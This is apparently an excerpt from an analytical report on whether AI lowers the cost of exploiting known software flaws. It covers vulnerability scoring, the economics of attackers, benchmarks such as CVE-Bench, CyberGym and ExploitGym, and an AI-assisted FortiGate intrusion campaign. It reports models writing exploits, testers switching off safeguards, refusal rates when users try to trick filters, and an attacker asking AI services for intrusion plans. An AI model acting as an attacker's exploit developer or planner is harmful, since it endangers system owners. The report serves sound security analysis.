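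FIRST, the industry forum that publishes EPSS, compared the two scores on about 139,000 flaws in October 2023. It looked at which flaws owners would have had to patch under each rule, and which of them attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days.

| Rule | Share of all flaws selected | Share of attacked flaws selected | Share of selected flaws that attackers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
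| EPSS score of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

CVSS identified more of the exploited flaws than EPSS, but it selected over half of all flaws to do so. EPSS identified far more exploited flaws for each flaw it selected, although it missed more than a third of those that attackers used. FIRST was testing its own product, and its attack data came from sensors that detect only the attacks they have been set up to recognise. A flaw in obscure software may therefore have a low EPSS score partly because nobody is monitoring for attacks on it.

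The same data include about 3,900 flaws that attackers tried to exploit in a single month, when KEV had about 1,000 entries in total. The share of flaws counted as exploited therefore depends heavily on who is counting and how much evidence they require.

CISA stopped requiring agencies to prioritise by CVSS in June 2026. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four factors that replaced it: whether the machine is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether success gives partial or total control. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that is at the most serious level on all four factors, and must check whether an attacker got in before the fix. They have until about 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines in every case. One reason CISA (2026) gave for the change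 is that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

The third factor roughly separates flaws that a scripted tool can exploit from those that need a person at some point. If an AI agent can do that person's step, the answer changes from no to yes, even though the software hasn't changed.

### How soon attackers exploit flaws, and how slowly owners patch

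About 31% of the breaches in the latest edition of Verizon's annual data breach study began with an exploited flaw, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Exploits overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives almost the same figure, 32%, for intrusions that Google's incident response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025.

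Mandiant and Verizon agree less than these figures suggest. Exploits had already led Mandiant's list of entry methods for five years, and stolen credentials began only 9% of its cases, as SecurityWeek reports. The sources probably differ because Mandiant counts intrusions that its own staff investigated, while Verizon combines data from many contributors, covering November 2024 to October 2025 according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Neither can count victims who never noticed a breach. Both percentages may also include zero-days, so patches would probably have prevented a smaller share of breaches.

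Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, which puts the average first attack a week before the patch. The mean alone can't establish Kutscher's conclusion that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, though they may well do so. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would also be −7. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, since they have no first attack to measure. Investigators may also find the first attack late or not at all, in which case the true mean is even earlier.

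For low-skilled attackers, what matters is when a working exploit becomes public. That took about 30 hours for React2Shell, though attackers were using the PHP flaw of October 2026 four days before its patches. The value of getting an exploit sooner depends on how fast owners patch. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. They describe the decline with a simple equation:

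machines still vulnerable after time t = Nθe^(−λt)

Here N is the number of machines that attackers could target, θ is the share that has the flaw at the start, and λ is the rate at which owners patch. If 90% of owners patch within 180 days, half of them do so within about 54 days. On that assumption, 98% of the vulnerable machines are still unpatched after 30 hours and 68% after 30 days. An AI agent that cut the wait for an exploit from 30 days to one would increase the number of unpatched machines it could exploit by about 45%. Cutting the wait from 30 hours to one hour would add less than 2%.

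Owners patched React2Shell much faster. Wiz estimated that about half of the exposed systems were patched after a week. Even at that rate, an instant exploit would have reached only about 13% more machines than one that took 30 hours. Faster exploitation matters most for flaws that attackers currently take weeks or months to exploit, or never exploit.

Patching seems to be getting slower. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the average time to patch rose by almost two weeks, and that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on owners falling behind than on AI. Some of Verizon's data on patching came from Tenable (2026), which sells software for finding and fixing weaknesses. Tenable also reports a significant increase in the number of KEV flaws that organisations faced. Data from companies like Tenable can only cover machines that somebody scans, so the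 owners who did not install the patch against WannaCry would be hard to find in it.

### Why most known flaws go unused

Herley (2014) points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that not everyone online can face a determined attacker who tries every possible attack, although computer security textbooks often start from a defender who does and so must block them all. With two billion people online, even two million attackers would each have a thousand people to attack. Most users neglect basic precautions and come to no regular harm, which is hard to explain if attackers use every available weakness.

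Herley argues that a criminal who wants money needs the average gain from an attack, counting failures, to exceed its average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley divides attacks into two kinds by how their costs grow. A scalable attack, such as spam or a worm, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for every victim, so doubling the number of victims roughly doubles the cost. Targeted attackers can make up for reaching so few people only by choosing victims who are worth much more than average, whom they must be able to identify.

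Choosing victims is difficult when profitable ones are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else, and few signs are. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shows that the number of victims worth attacking falls sharply as profitable victims become rarer.

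Florêncio and Herley apply the same reasoning to weak defences in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Some people use their dog's name as a bank password, so anyone who learns the name can get into the account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the few accounts it would open are worth. An attack that works on one person can therefore lose money when tried on everybody.

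Access to a machine is often worth very little. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 for a thousand compromised computers, or 10 to 18 cents each. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords also needs people who will pass the money on before the bank notices. Each of them is useful only once or twice. These figures are old, and ransomware has since become a much better way to make money. But they show that harm to victims is a poor guide to an attacker's income, because cleaning up a computer can cost its owner a thousand times what the attacker earned from it.

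Specialisation has made it easier for attackers to profit from access to victims' systems. Kutscher describes groups that break in and then hand their access to others, such as ransomware gangs. The median time between the first break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection. Fixed scripts are enough to explain this speedup.

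Allodi, Massacci and Williams add the cost of writing exploits. They cite earlier findings that web attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 published flaws, and that CVSS scores had little correlation with real attacks. Their "work-averse" attacker doesn't write a new exploit while an old one still brings in enough money. In their model, the attacker postpones a new exploit for as long as

C / (rN) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × Δθ

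- *C* is the cost of developing the new exploit.
- *r* is the attacker's income per machine, so *rN* is the income if every machine could be compromised.
- *δ* is the discount rate, which measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later.
- *Δθ* is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would open up.

A cheaper exploit, which makes the left side smaller, or one that opens up more new machines, which makes the right side larger, can lead the attacker to act. If the new flaw is in the same version of a program as one the attacker already exploits, Δθ is zero and the attacker has no reason to exploit it. The researchers therefore predicted that attackers would mostly use one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and wait a long time before adding another.

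They tested this by comparing pairs of attacks on the same computer, using data collected by 2013 from Symantec's security software on more than a million computers. For every type of software they examined, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. For browser plug-ins, attacks on a different flaw in another version came next, and attacks on a different flaw in the same version were rarest, as predicted. The results for servers were mixed. A second attack became as likely to use a new flaw as the old one after about 800 days. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), similarly found that attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

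Attackers adopted React2Shell within days, which is consistent with the inequality even though it looks like a counterexample. Once a working exploit was public, C was close to zero for everyone else, and the flaw opened up a great many new machines, so the inequality favours acting at once. A more serious problem is that the model assumes owners start patching the new flaw only when the attacker starts exploiting it. Real owners start when the patch comes out, so an attacker who waits 800 days will find far fewer vulnerable machines. The model therefore probably makes delay look more attractive than it is.

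### A break-even calculation

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

The invented figures below assume that the attacker compromises 2% of installations and earns $2 from each.

| Target | Installations | Victims | Income | Cost of exploit | Profit or loss |
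|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program, human expert | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | +$20,000 |
| Rarely installed program, human expert | 2,000 | 40 | $80 | $5,000 | −$4,920 |
| Rarely installed program, language model | 2,000 | 40 | $80 | $50 | +$30 |

The rare program is easier to attack, and an exploit for it costs only a quarter as much. But the program has 1/500 as many users, so a human expert loses nearly all the money spent on the exploit. The number of installations an attacker needs to break even is the cost of the exploit divided by the average income per installation, which is 4 cents (2% of $2). A $5,000 exploit therefore needs 125,000 installations, and a $50 exploit needs 1,250.

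A profit of $30 is too small to be worth a criminal's time. But a model could do the same for a thousand rare programs and earn $30,000, more than the popular program brings in. If the flaw in the rare program is already public, the attacker has to pay only for the exploit. If an expert's exploit costs $1,000, the attacker breaks even at 25,000 installations. The rare program has fewer than that, so it is still safe from human attackers even if it is insecure.

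### The case for attacks on many small targets

Criminals have generally had to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and a careful attack on a few. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will let criminals make careful attacks on a great many people, in two ways. Models can look for simple flaws in software that no human found worth examining. They can also read the data on each compromised machine and work out what its owner would pay most to protect, whereas criminals using ordinary ransomware make the same demand of every victim.

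To test the first idea, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the code of 200 small Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported a flaw in 54 of them. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them highly severe. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 for each confirmed flaw and $90 for each highly severe one.

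For the second idea, they used half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its reports were wrong. Language models found over 600, with an error rate below 5%. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so the models would be worth using only if the extra passwords were worth more than about 40 cents each. Another model worked out from one employee's messages that he was having an affair with a colleague, which a search for fixed patterns could hardly have found. Running that model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

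Carlini and colleagues accept that some of these attacks cost too much to be worthwhile at 2025 prices. The three severe flaws affected fewer than 3,000 users in total. Even an attacker who compromised all their computers and sold them at 18 cents each, the top of Herley's price range, would have earned less than $540. Carlini and colleagues expect the cost to keep falling. One model in their tests was more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and better at finding passwords.

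They probably underestimate how much the model's mistakes would cost an attacker. They argue that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. But in their own experiment 35 of the 54 reports were wrong, and a person had to check all 54. At one hour per report and $50 an hour, checking would cost $2,700, ten times the cost of running the model. Herley had already warned that false positives can use up an attacker's profits. The model in the experiment could not yet produce working exploits to test its own reports, but newer models can write exploits, which removes much of this cost and makes the objection weaker than it was in 2025.

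Herley's point that gaining access isn't the same as getting money is harder to answer. A model that finds twice as many bank passwords doesn't help a criminal whose main difficulty is moving the stolen funds. Blackmail avoids that difficulty because the victim makes the payment, but the criminal has to persuade a frightened person to pay, and some victims will refuse or go to the police. If handling each victim costs even $1, the $30 profit in the table becomes a $10 loss.

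Tailored attacks are still targeted attacks in Herley's sense, because the attacker pays for the model's work on every victim. Models cut that cost from hours of skilled labour to dollars or cents, but running a script again costs almost nothing. An agent is therefore worth paying for only if the attacker earns more from each victim than the agent costs to run, or if the agent gets into machines that the script can't.

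Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, though this may help least with the most neglected software. Carlini and colleagues reported each flaw to the developer of the affected extension. One developer replied and fixed the flaw, and the others didn't answer.

There was little sign of a shift to small targets in 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Mandiant did see QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program, look for AI tools installed on the victim's machine and use them to search for configuration files. QUIETVAULT's instructions to those tools were fixed in advance, so it was closer to a script that used AI than to an agent.

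However, such a shift would be hard to see in any of these records. A shop that loses its customer list through a plug-in with 800 users is unlikely to hire Mandiant, and the flaw may never get a CVE number, which CISA requires before adding a flaw to KEV.

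## The 2024 Illinois experiment on known vulnerabilities and the tests that followed

Neglected software is worth attacking only if someone can cheaply turn its public flaws into working exploits. In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois published an early and much-quoted measurement of how well AI could do this, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024). They tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 against 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. Both figures are long out of date, but the objections to them also apply to many newer tests.

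### The experiment and its costs

The researchers used only open-source software, because they needed to install vulnerable copies in a sealed environment, and they left out flaws they couldn't reproduce. Most of the 15 vulnerabilities were in web applications, and eight were rated high or critical in severity. One, a weakness in how online shops handle simultaneous requests, had no CVE number. Thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange.

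The agent could run commands, search the web and browse websites. It had five attempts at each flaw, and the researchers counted the flaw as exploited if any attempt worked. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) failed on every flaw. So did ZAP and Metasploit, two tools that security testers use to look for weaknesses.

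An attempt cost $3.52 on average, mostly for the web pages and logs that the model had to read. This gives the best-known figure in the paper after the 87%:

cost per exploit = $3.52 / 0.40 = $8.80

Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. Half an hour is probably too little, since the same group later reported that setting up and exploiting a single flaw by hand took 5 to 24 hours, which would cost $250 to $1,200 at that rate. At the 4 cents per installation the attacker earned in the earlier break-even example, an $8.80 exploit pays for itself after 220 installations. But an attacker wouldn't pay for an agent or an expert if a free exploit were already online.

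### What the gap between 87% and 7% shows

With only 15 flaws, chance could have changed both results a lot. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 62% to 96% with the description and 1% to 30% without it. They don't overlap, so the description almost certainly helped with flaws like these. The intervals don't account for how the researchers chose the flaws, and flaws that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to exploit.

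It is less clear how the description helped. An agent can learn from it where the flaw is and what sort of attack to try, but can also use it as something to search for. The experiment could not show whether the agent worked out an exploit from the description or used the description to find somebody else's exploit.

Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, but one of their results doesn't fit that conclusion well. Without the vulnerability descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four. The descriptions therefore seem to have helped with exploitation too, perhaps by leading the agent to published exploits, though five cases are too few to be sure.

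The 87% figure is more relevant to a threat model of known vulnerabilities, because real attackers can read the descriptions and search the web. The 7% is a better guide to zero-days, though it was soon out of date even for those.

### Rohlf's criticism and the replies

The security researcher Chris Rohlf found exploits online for 11 of the 15 flaws. *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) describes most of them as a few lines long and linked from the US government's vulnerability database. In Rohlf's view, GPT-4 had worked as an intelligent scanner that fetched and applied existing exploits, which is useful automation but not a new ability to hack. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the published exploits contained.

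This is a strong objection, but it doesn't explain every success. The agent exploited 13 flaws, so it must have exploited at least two for which Rohlf had found no public exploit.

The same numbers allow a fairer comparison with scripted tools than the paper's. Fang and colleagues couldn't run the two scanners on several of the flaws, and they acknowledged that the scanners cannot exploit anything by themselves, so the scanners' score of zero means little. A script containing the 11 public exploits might have succeeded on 11 of the 15 flaws, or 73%, if every exploit worked as posted. On that estimate, the agent exploited two more flaws than the script would have, and it spared the attacker the work of collecting and testing 11 exploits. That work is easy for an expert, but a low-skilled attacker may be unable to do it.

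Rohlf also objected that 15 flaws are a tiny share of the thousands disclosed each year, and that nobody could check the result because the researchers had released no code, prompts or output. In an interview with Gregory (2024) for IBM, another sceptic described language models as "a co-pilot for hacking" that needs human instruction, and wondered whether the agent had worked without any.

Fang and colleagues do not seem to have answered Rohlf directly, but their paper had already addressed some of his points. The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws (82%) that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't simply have memorised the exploits, though it could have found them through web search. The researchers said OpenAI had asked them not to publish their prompts, and they offered to share them on request. Rohlf thought withholding the prompts protected nobody, since defenders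 should assume that criminals have similar tools.

The closest thing to a reply came a year later, when several of the same researchers built a larger test, published its code and described their earlier tests as too limited.

### CVE-Bench and access to web applications

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 flaws in open-source web applications, all disclosed within a six-week period in 2024 and nearly all with severity scores between 9.0 and 9.8. An agent passes if it achieves any of eight results, such as reading secret files, changing the database, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. Most of these results would be useful to an attacker, so a pass usually means much more than a crash. However, the targets are ordinary installations in a laboratory, and nobody is monitoring them or trying to remove an intruder.

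The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, did far worse than might be expected from the 87%. The paper's figures for the best result conflict. Its summary gives 13%, but its results section gives 13% without the description and 25% with it. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on security agents, lists at most 12.5% (five of 40 flaws) for agents that had the description, so 13% seems the safer figure.

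Some of the successes relied heavily on an older scripted tool that tests websites for one common kind of database flaw. In one case, the tool had already confirmed the flaw, but the agents then tried 12 inputs of their own and went back to the tool only after all of them had failed. The tool then extracted the data. The agents' main contribution here was recognising which tool suited the target.

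By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI gives its models neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. Under similar conditions, GPT-4 had exploited one of 15 flaws.

Most of that improvement must be real, but 90% is probably too high. *CyberEvolver* reports that auditors found faults in the original grading, which GPT-5.3-Codex was still scored with. The current version of the test also replaces one of the original goals, uploading a file, with running code on the server. The vulnerabilities had been public for about 20 months when the model came out, so its training data may have included them. Rohlf's objection to web search may also apply, because OpenAI runs a version of the test in which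 the model can browse.

### CyberGym, ExploitGym and the step from a crash to control

A crash shows that an attacker can trigger a flaw. To gain more than disruption, the attacker usually has to control what the program does next, which used to take rare expertise. CyberGym and ExploitGym measure these two steps separately.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw. It passes if it produces an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. The researchers added checks that stop the program at the first memory error, so some of these inputs might not crash an ordinary copy. At first the best result was 22%, from OpenAI's GPT-5. By June 2026 a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had reached 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new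 GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

Scores can't rise much above that. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the true ceiling is lower than the 95% this implies. CyberGym scores are therefore no longer useful for distinguishing between the strongest models.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CyberGym with the same lead author, starts where CyberGym stops, giving agents an input that already triggers a flaw and two hours to turn it into an exploit. To pass, an agent must use that flaw to run code it has no permission to run and read a secret that only such code can reach. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and from V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages).

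In the main test, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of a program's data in memory. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations in April 2026, exploited 157 of the flaws (17%). GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15.

These scores are too low in one respect, because they count flaws that can't give anyone control. The researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can, so Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the feasible ones. It was also still adding successes when the researchers let it run for six hours. The scores also leave out cases where an agent gained control through an easier flaw nearby, and agents often abandoned their assigned flaw for one of these. This omission matters more for estimating harm, because an attacker doesn't care which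 flaw gives control. With these cases included, Mythos Preview gained control 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times.

These figures are too high in another respect, because real machines have their defences switched on. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the defences enabled, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120, and GPT-5.4 on three. The weaker models succeeded on none.

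These defences protect against memory errors and would do little against a flaw like React2Shell, where the server carries out a stranger's request. Low-skilled attackers have good reason to prefer such flaws, so CVE-Bench is the better guide to what they could do with an agent. ExploitGym measures whether agents can exploit harder flaws that mass attackers have mostly left alone.

Scores on ExploitGym rose again in the second half of 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. These scores are not comparable with the 17% from May, because the companies evidently ran the test in a more favourable way. Neowin's article gives GPT-5.5 almost 26% on the same test, twice what Wang, Schiller and their co-authors measured. The rise from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 42% for GPT-6 Astra is probably a fairer comparison.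 It would mean that Astra exploited about two-thirds of the flaws that can be exploited at all. OpenAI measured Astra's score without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

A smaller test, ExploitBench, leaves V8's own defences on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice through 21 of the test's 41 flaws, while the other Claude models tested managed none. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, and built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze. The newer flaws may be harder and OpenAI may have scored them more strictly, but so large a drop suggests that published exploits still help models a great deal with old flaws.

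### Mythos Preview on recent patches

Rohlf had proposed a better experiment, giving the model a flaw's description but no internet access. Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2026, using patches instead of descriptions. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) showed six Claude models what 18 security fixes had changed in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. They included Mozilla's severity rating for each flaw, but not Mozilla's description of it.

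Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 flaws and a working exploit for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced 11 crashes but only two exploits. CyberGym and ExploitGym showed the same pattern, and Anthropic later reported it for Claude Opus 5, which had become better at identifying flaws but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

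The researchers then tried 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, all from after the models' training data ended. Windows is harder because its source code is secret, so the models had to work from the compiled program. This time, Microsoft's notes on each flaw were available. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the system, for about $2,200 in total, and eight to gain full control, for $15,700. No other model gained control through any of the 21.

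An exploit that costs about $2,000 is more than 200 times as expensive as one in the Illinois experiment, where most of the exploits were already public. At 4 cents per installation, the attacker would need about 50,000 installations to break even, and Windows has far more than that.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview used 13 of them to crash the system. Owners use such ratings to decide what to patch first, but the ratings are based on the assumption that attackers are human and will find some flaws too much trouble to exploit.

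The Firefox results also show a weakness in how open-source projects release fixes. A fix appears in Firefox's public source code before users can install it, and for these flaws the median wait was 19 days. An attacker who turns the fix into an exploit within hours can attack any copy of Firefox until the update is released, because no user has the patch yet.

Neither set of exploits would be enough for a mass attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine by itself, so a real attacker would still have to escape from the rest of the browser. The Windows flaws only help someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". The exploits took longer than an afternoon, and the people running the tests were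 specialists who had prepared the tools, switched off the safeguards and built the system that checked the results.

None of these tests used a hardened target, where an attacker would need a zero-day or some other way in. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks and found a clear advance, but Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. By September there was firmer evidence about a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks in expert-led tests for OpenAI.

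Such attacks are still far from routine. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, describes tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra completed 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for its predecessor, and 30% of the medium ones.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, some critics suspected the company of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

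Epoch AI gave two explanations for the disagreement. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so those tests could hardly separate them. The newer tests, including ExploitGym, showed a difference.

The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after some of the organisations had received Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so more searching may explain part of the increase. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked.

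The uncertainty about discovery matters less for known vulnerabilities, because someone has already found the flaw, so the half of Epoch AI's conclusion that affects this threat model is the better-supported one. A seven-month lead is also short. GPT-6 Astra's scores, five months after Mythos Preview appeared, suggest that other developers caught up about as fast as the trend implied.

### Open-weight models and limited attackers

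A low-skilled attacker is unlikely to have the access these researchers had. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off safeguards for approved testers, while ordinary customers have to get past filters and may lose their accounts. People who run an open-weight model themselves have no provider to filter their requests or close their accounts. In mid-2026, one of the strongest open-weight models was GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The CyberGym scores below come from LLM Stats, a site that collects test results, and the rest from Wang, Schiller and their co-authors.

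| Model | Crashes reproduced (CyberGym) | Exploits, defences off (ExploitGym, of 898) | Exploits, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 120 | 21 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 68.7% | 4 | 0 |

GLM-5.1 is not far behind Mythos Preview on the first measure, crashes, but Mythos Preview produced almost 40 times as many exploits on the second. Judging open-weight models by crashes alone would therefore badly overestimate what an attacker could do with them. The comparison is slightly unfair to GLM-5.1, which refused 23 of the tasks and used nearly the whole two hours on most of the others. Counting exploits through any flaw, GLM-5.1 succeeded 11 times, about a twentieth of Mythos Preview's 226.

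Some people made a similar mistake about Mythos Preview. The security start-up AISLE found that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model, and some concluded that the small models were just as capable. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE had in effect asked the models to describe a lockpick, not to make one. AISLE itself accepted that building working exploits might need a model as strong as Mythos.

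A weaker model may be more useful to a limited attacker than the strongest one. With OpenAI's usual filters on and no attempt to trick them, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits on ExploitGym, while GLM-5.1 produced four. Attackers try to trick the filters and sometimes succeed. In OpenAI's tests of such tricks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and the previous model refused 59%, although separate monitoring may stop some of the requests that a model doesn't refuse.

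Open-weight models have also improved quickly. In 2024, all eight that Fang and colleagues tested failed to exploit any of the flaws, even with the descriptions and web search. GLM-5.1's results date from May and June 2026, and newer open models will probably do better.

ExploitGym also sets a harder task than many attackers face. Its agents must write an exploit from a crash, while many attackers only need to find a public exploit and adjust it to a particular server. GLM-5.1's four exploits are therefore little evidence of how well it would do on the easier task, which is what Rohlf thought GPT-4 had been doing. Small models were good enough to drive some of the laboratory worms of May and June 2026.

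## The FortiGate campaign of early 2026, by a low-skilled attacker with AI tools

FortiGate devices are firewalls, made by the American company Fortinet, that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Many also let staff connect from home. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, someone broke into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries, about 15 a day, using at least two commercial AI services. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, attributes the campaign to a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably motivated by money and with no known link to a state. It rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The case gives some idea of what such an attacker does with AI on real networks, which laboratory tests can't show.

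### Weak passwords on exposed management pages

A FortiGate has a management page where administrators log in to change its settings. The owners of the affected devices had left that page open to the internet with a weak or reused password and without a second check such as a code from a phone. The attacker searched for these pages and tried common passwords. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any FortiGate vulnerability.

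The attacker did not get in through a known vulnerability in the strict sense, so installing updates did not reduce an owner's exposure to this attack. Anyone who estimated the risk to these firewalls from CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws would have missed this campaign.

CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* (2026) describes a second analysis, by an independent researcher, of what appears to be the same campaign. After breaking into one victim, an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region, the attacker copied the firewall's settings and probably used a flaw with a 2019 CVE number to recover the passwords stored in them. Some of those passwords also worked on the company's internal network.

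Inside victims' networks, the attacker tried to exploit known vulnerabilities in other products and mostly failed. According to the attacker's notes, which AWS read, the attempts failed because the owner had patched the software, the service was unreachable, or the flaw did not affect that version of the operating system. The three flaws AWS names have CVE numbers from 2019, 2023 and 2024, so owners probably had at least a year to patch each one. The attacker concluded that one victim's most important machines were "well-protected".

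### What the attacker's files revealed

Investigators know this much because the attacker kept attack plans, victims' settings and source code unencrypted on a public server. There were 1,402 files in total, according to *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026). Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, separately saw FortiGate devices communicating with the server Amazon had identified.

AWS concluded from the code that a language model had written much of it. Many comments only repeated the name of the function they described, more effort had gone into formatting than into making the programs reliable, and the programs broke on unusual input. Beginners also write code like that, so these signs are not conclusive. The other files are better evidence. They include attack plans with estimated success rates and times for each step, and CyberInsider reports folders of saved prompts and results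 from Anthropic's Claude. In one case, the attacker had given an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach machines the attacker had not yet been able to access.

The attacker's failures are the main evidence of low skill. According to AWS, the attacker could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, but could not repair an exploit that failed or find another approach when a plan didn't fit the network. The attacker also left the whole operation on an open server, which suggests inexperience, though skilled criminals make that mistake too.

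AWS attributes the large amount of software to AI and the failures to the person. This reasoning risks being circular, because the files don't always show which was responsible. A capable but lazy programmer who let a model write everything would leave similar code. The model may also have caused some of the failures by writing plans that were technically correct but did not suit the target network.

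### What AI supplied and what it did not

The attacker used AI to plan attacks, write code and work at a larger scale. They had programs in several programming languages for sorting stolen settings, mapping networks and displaying the results. AWS writes that so much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team. Williams reports that the attacker was using a publicly available AI attack tool in December 2025 and had replaced it with a custom system within eight weeks. That system sent information about each network to Claude and to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the models returned a plan of attack.

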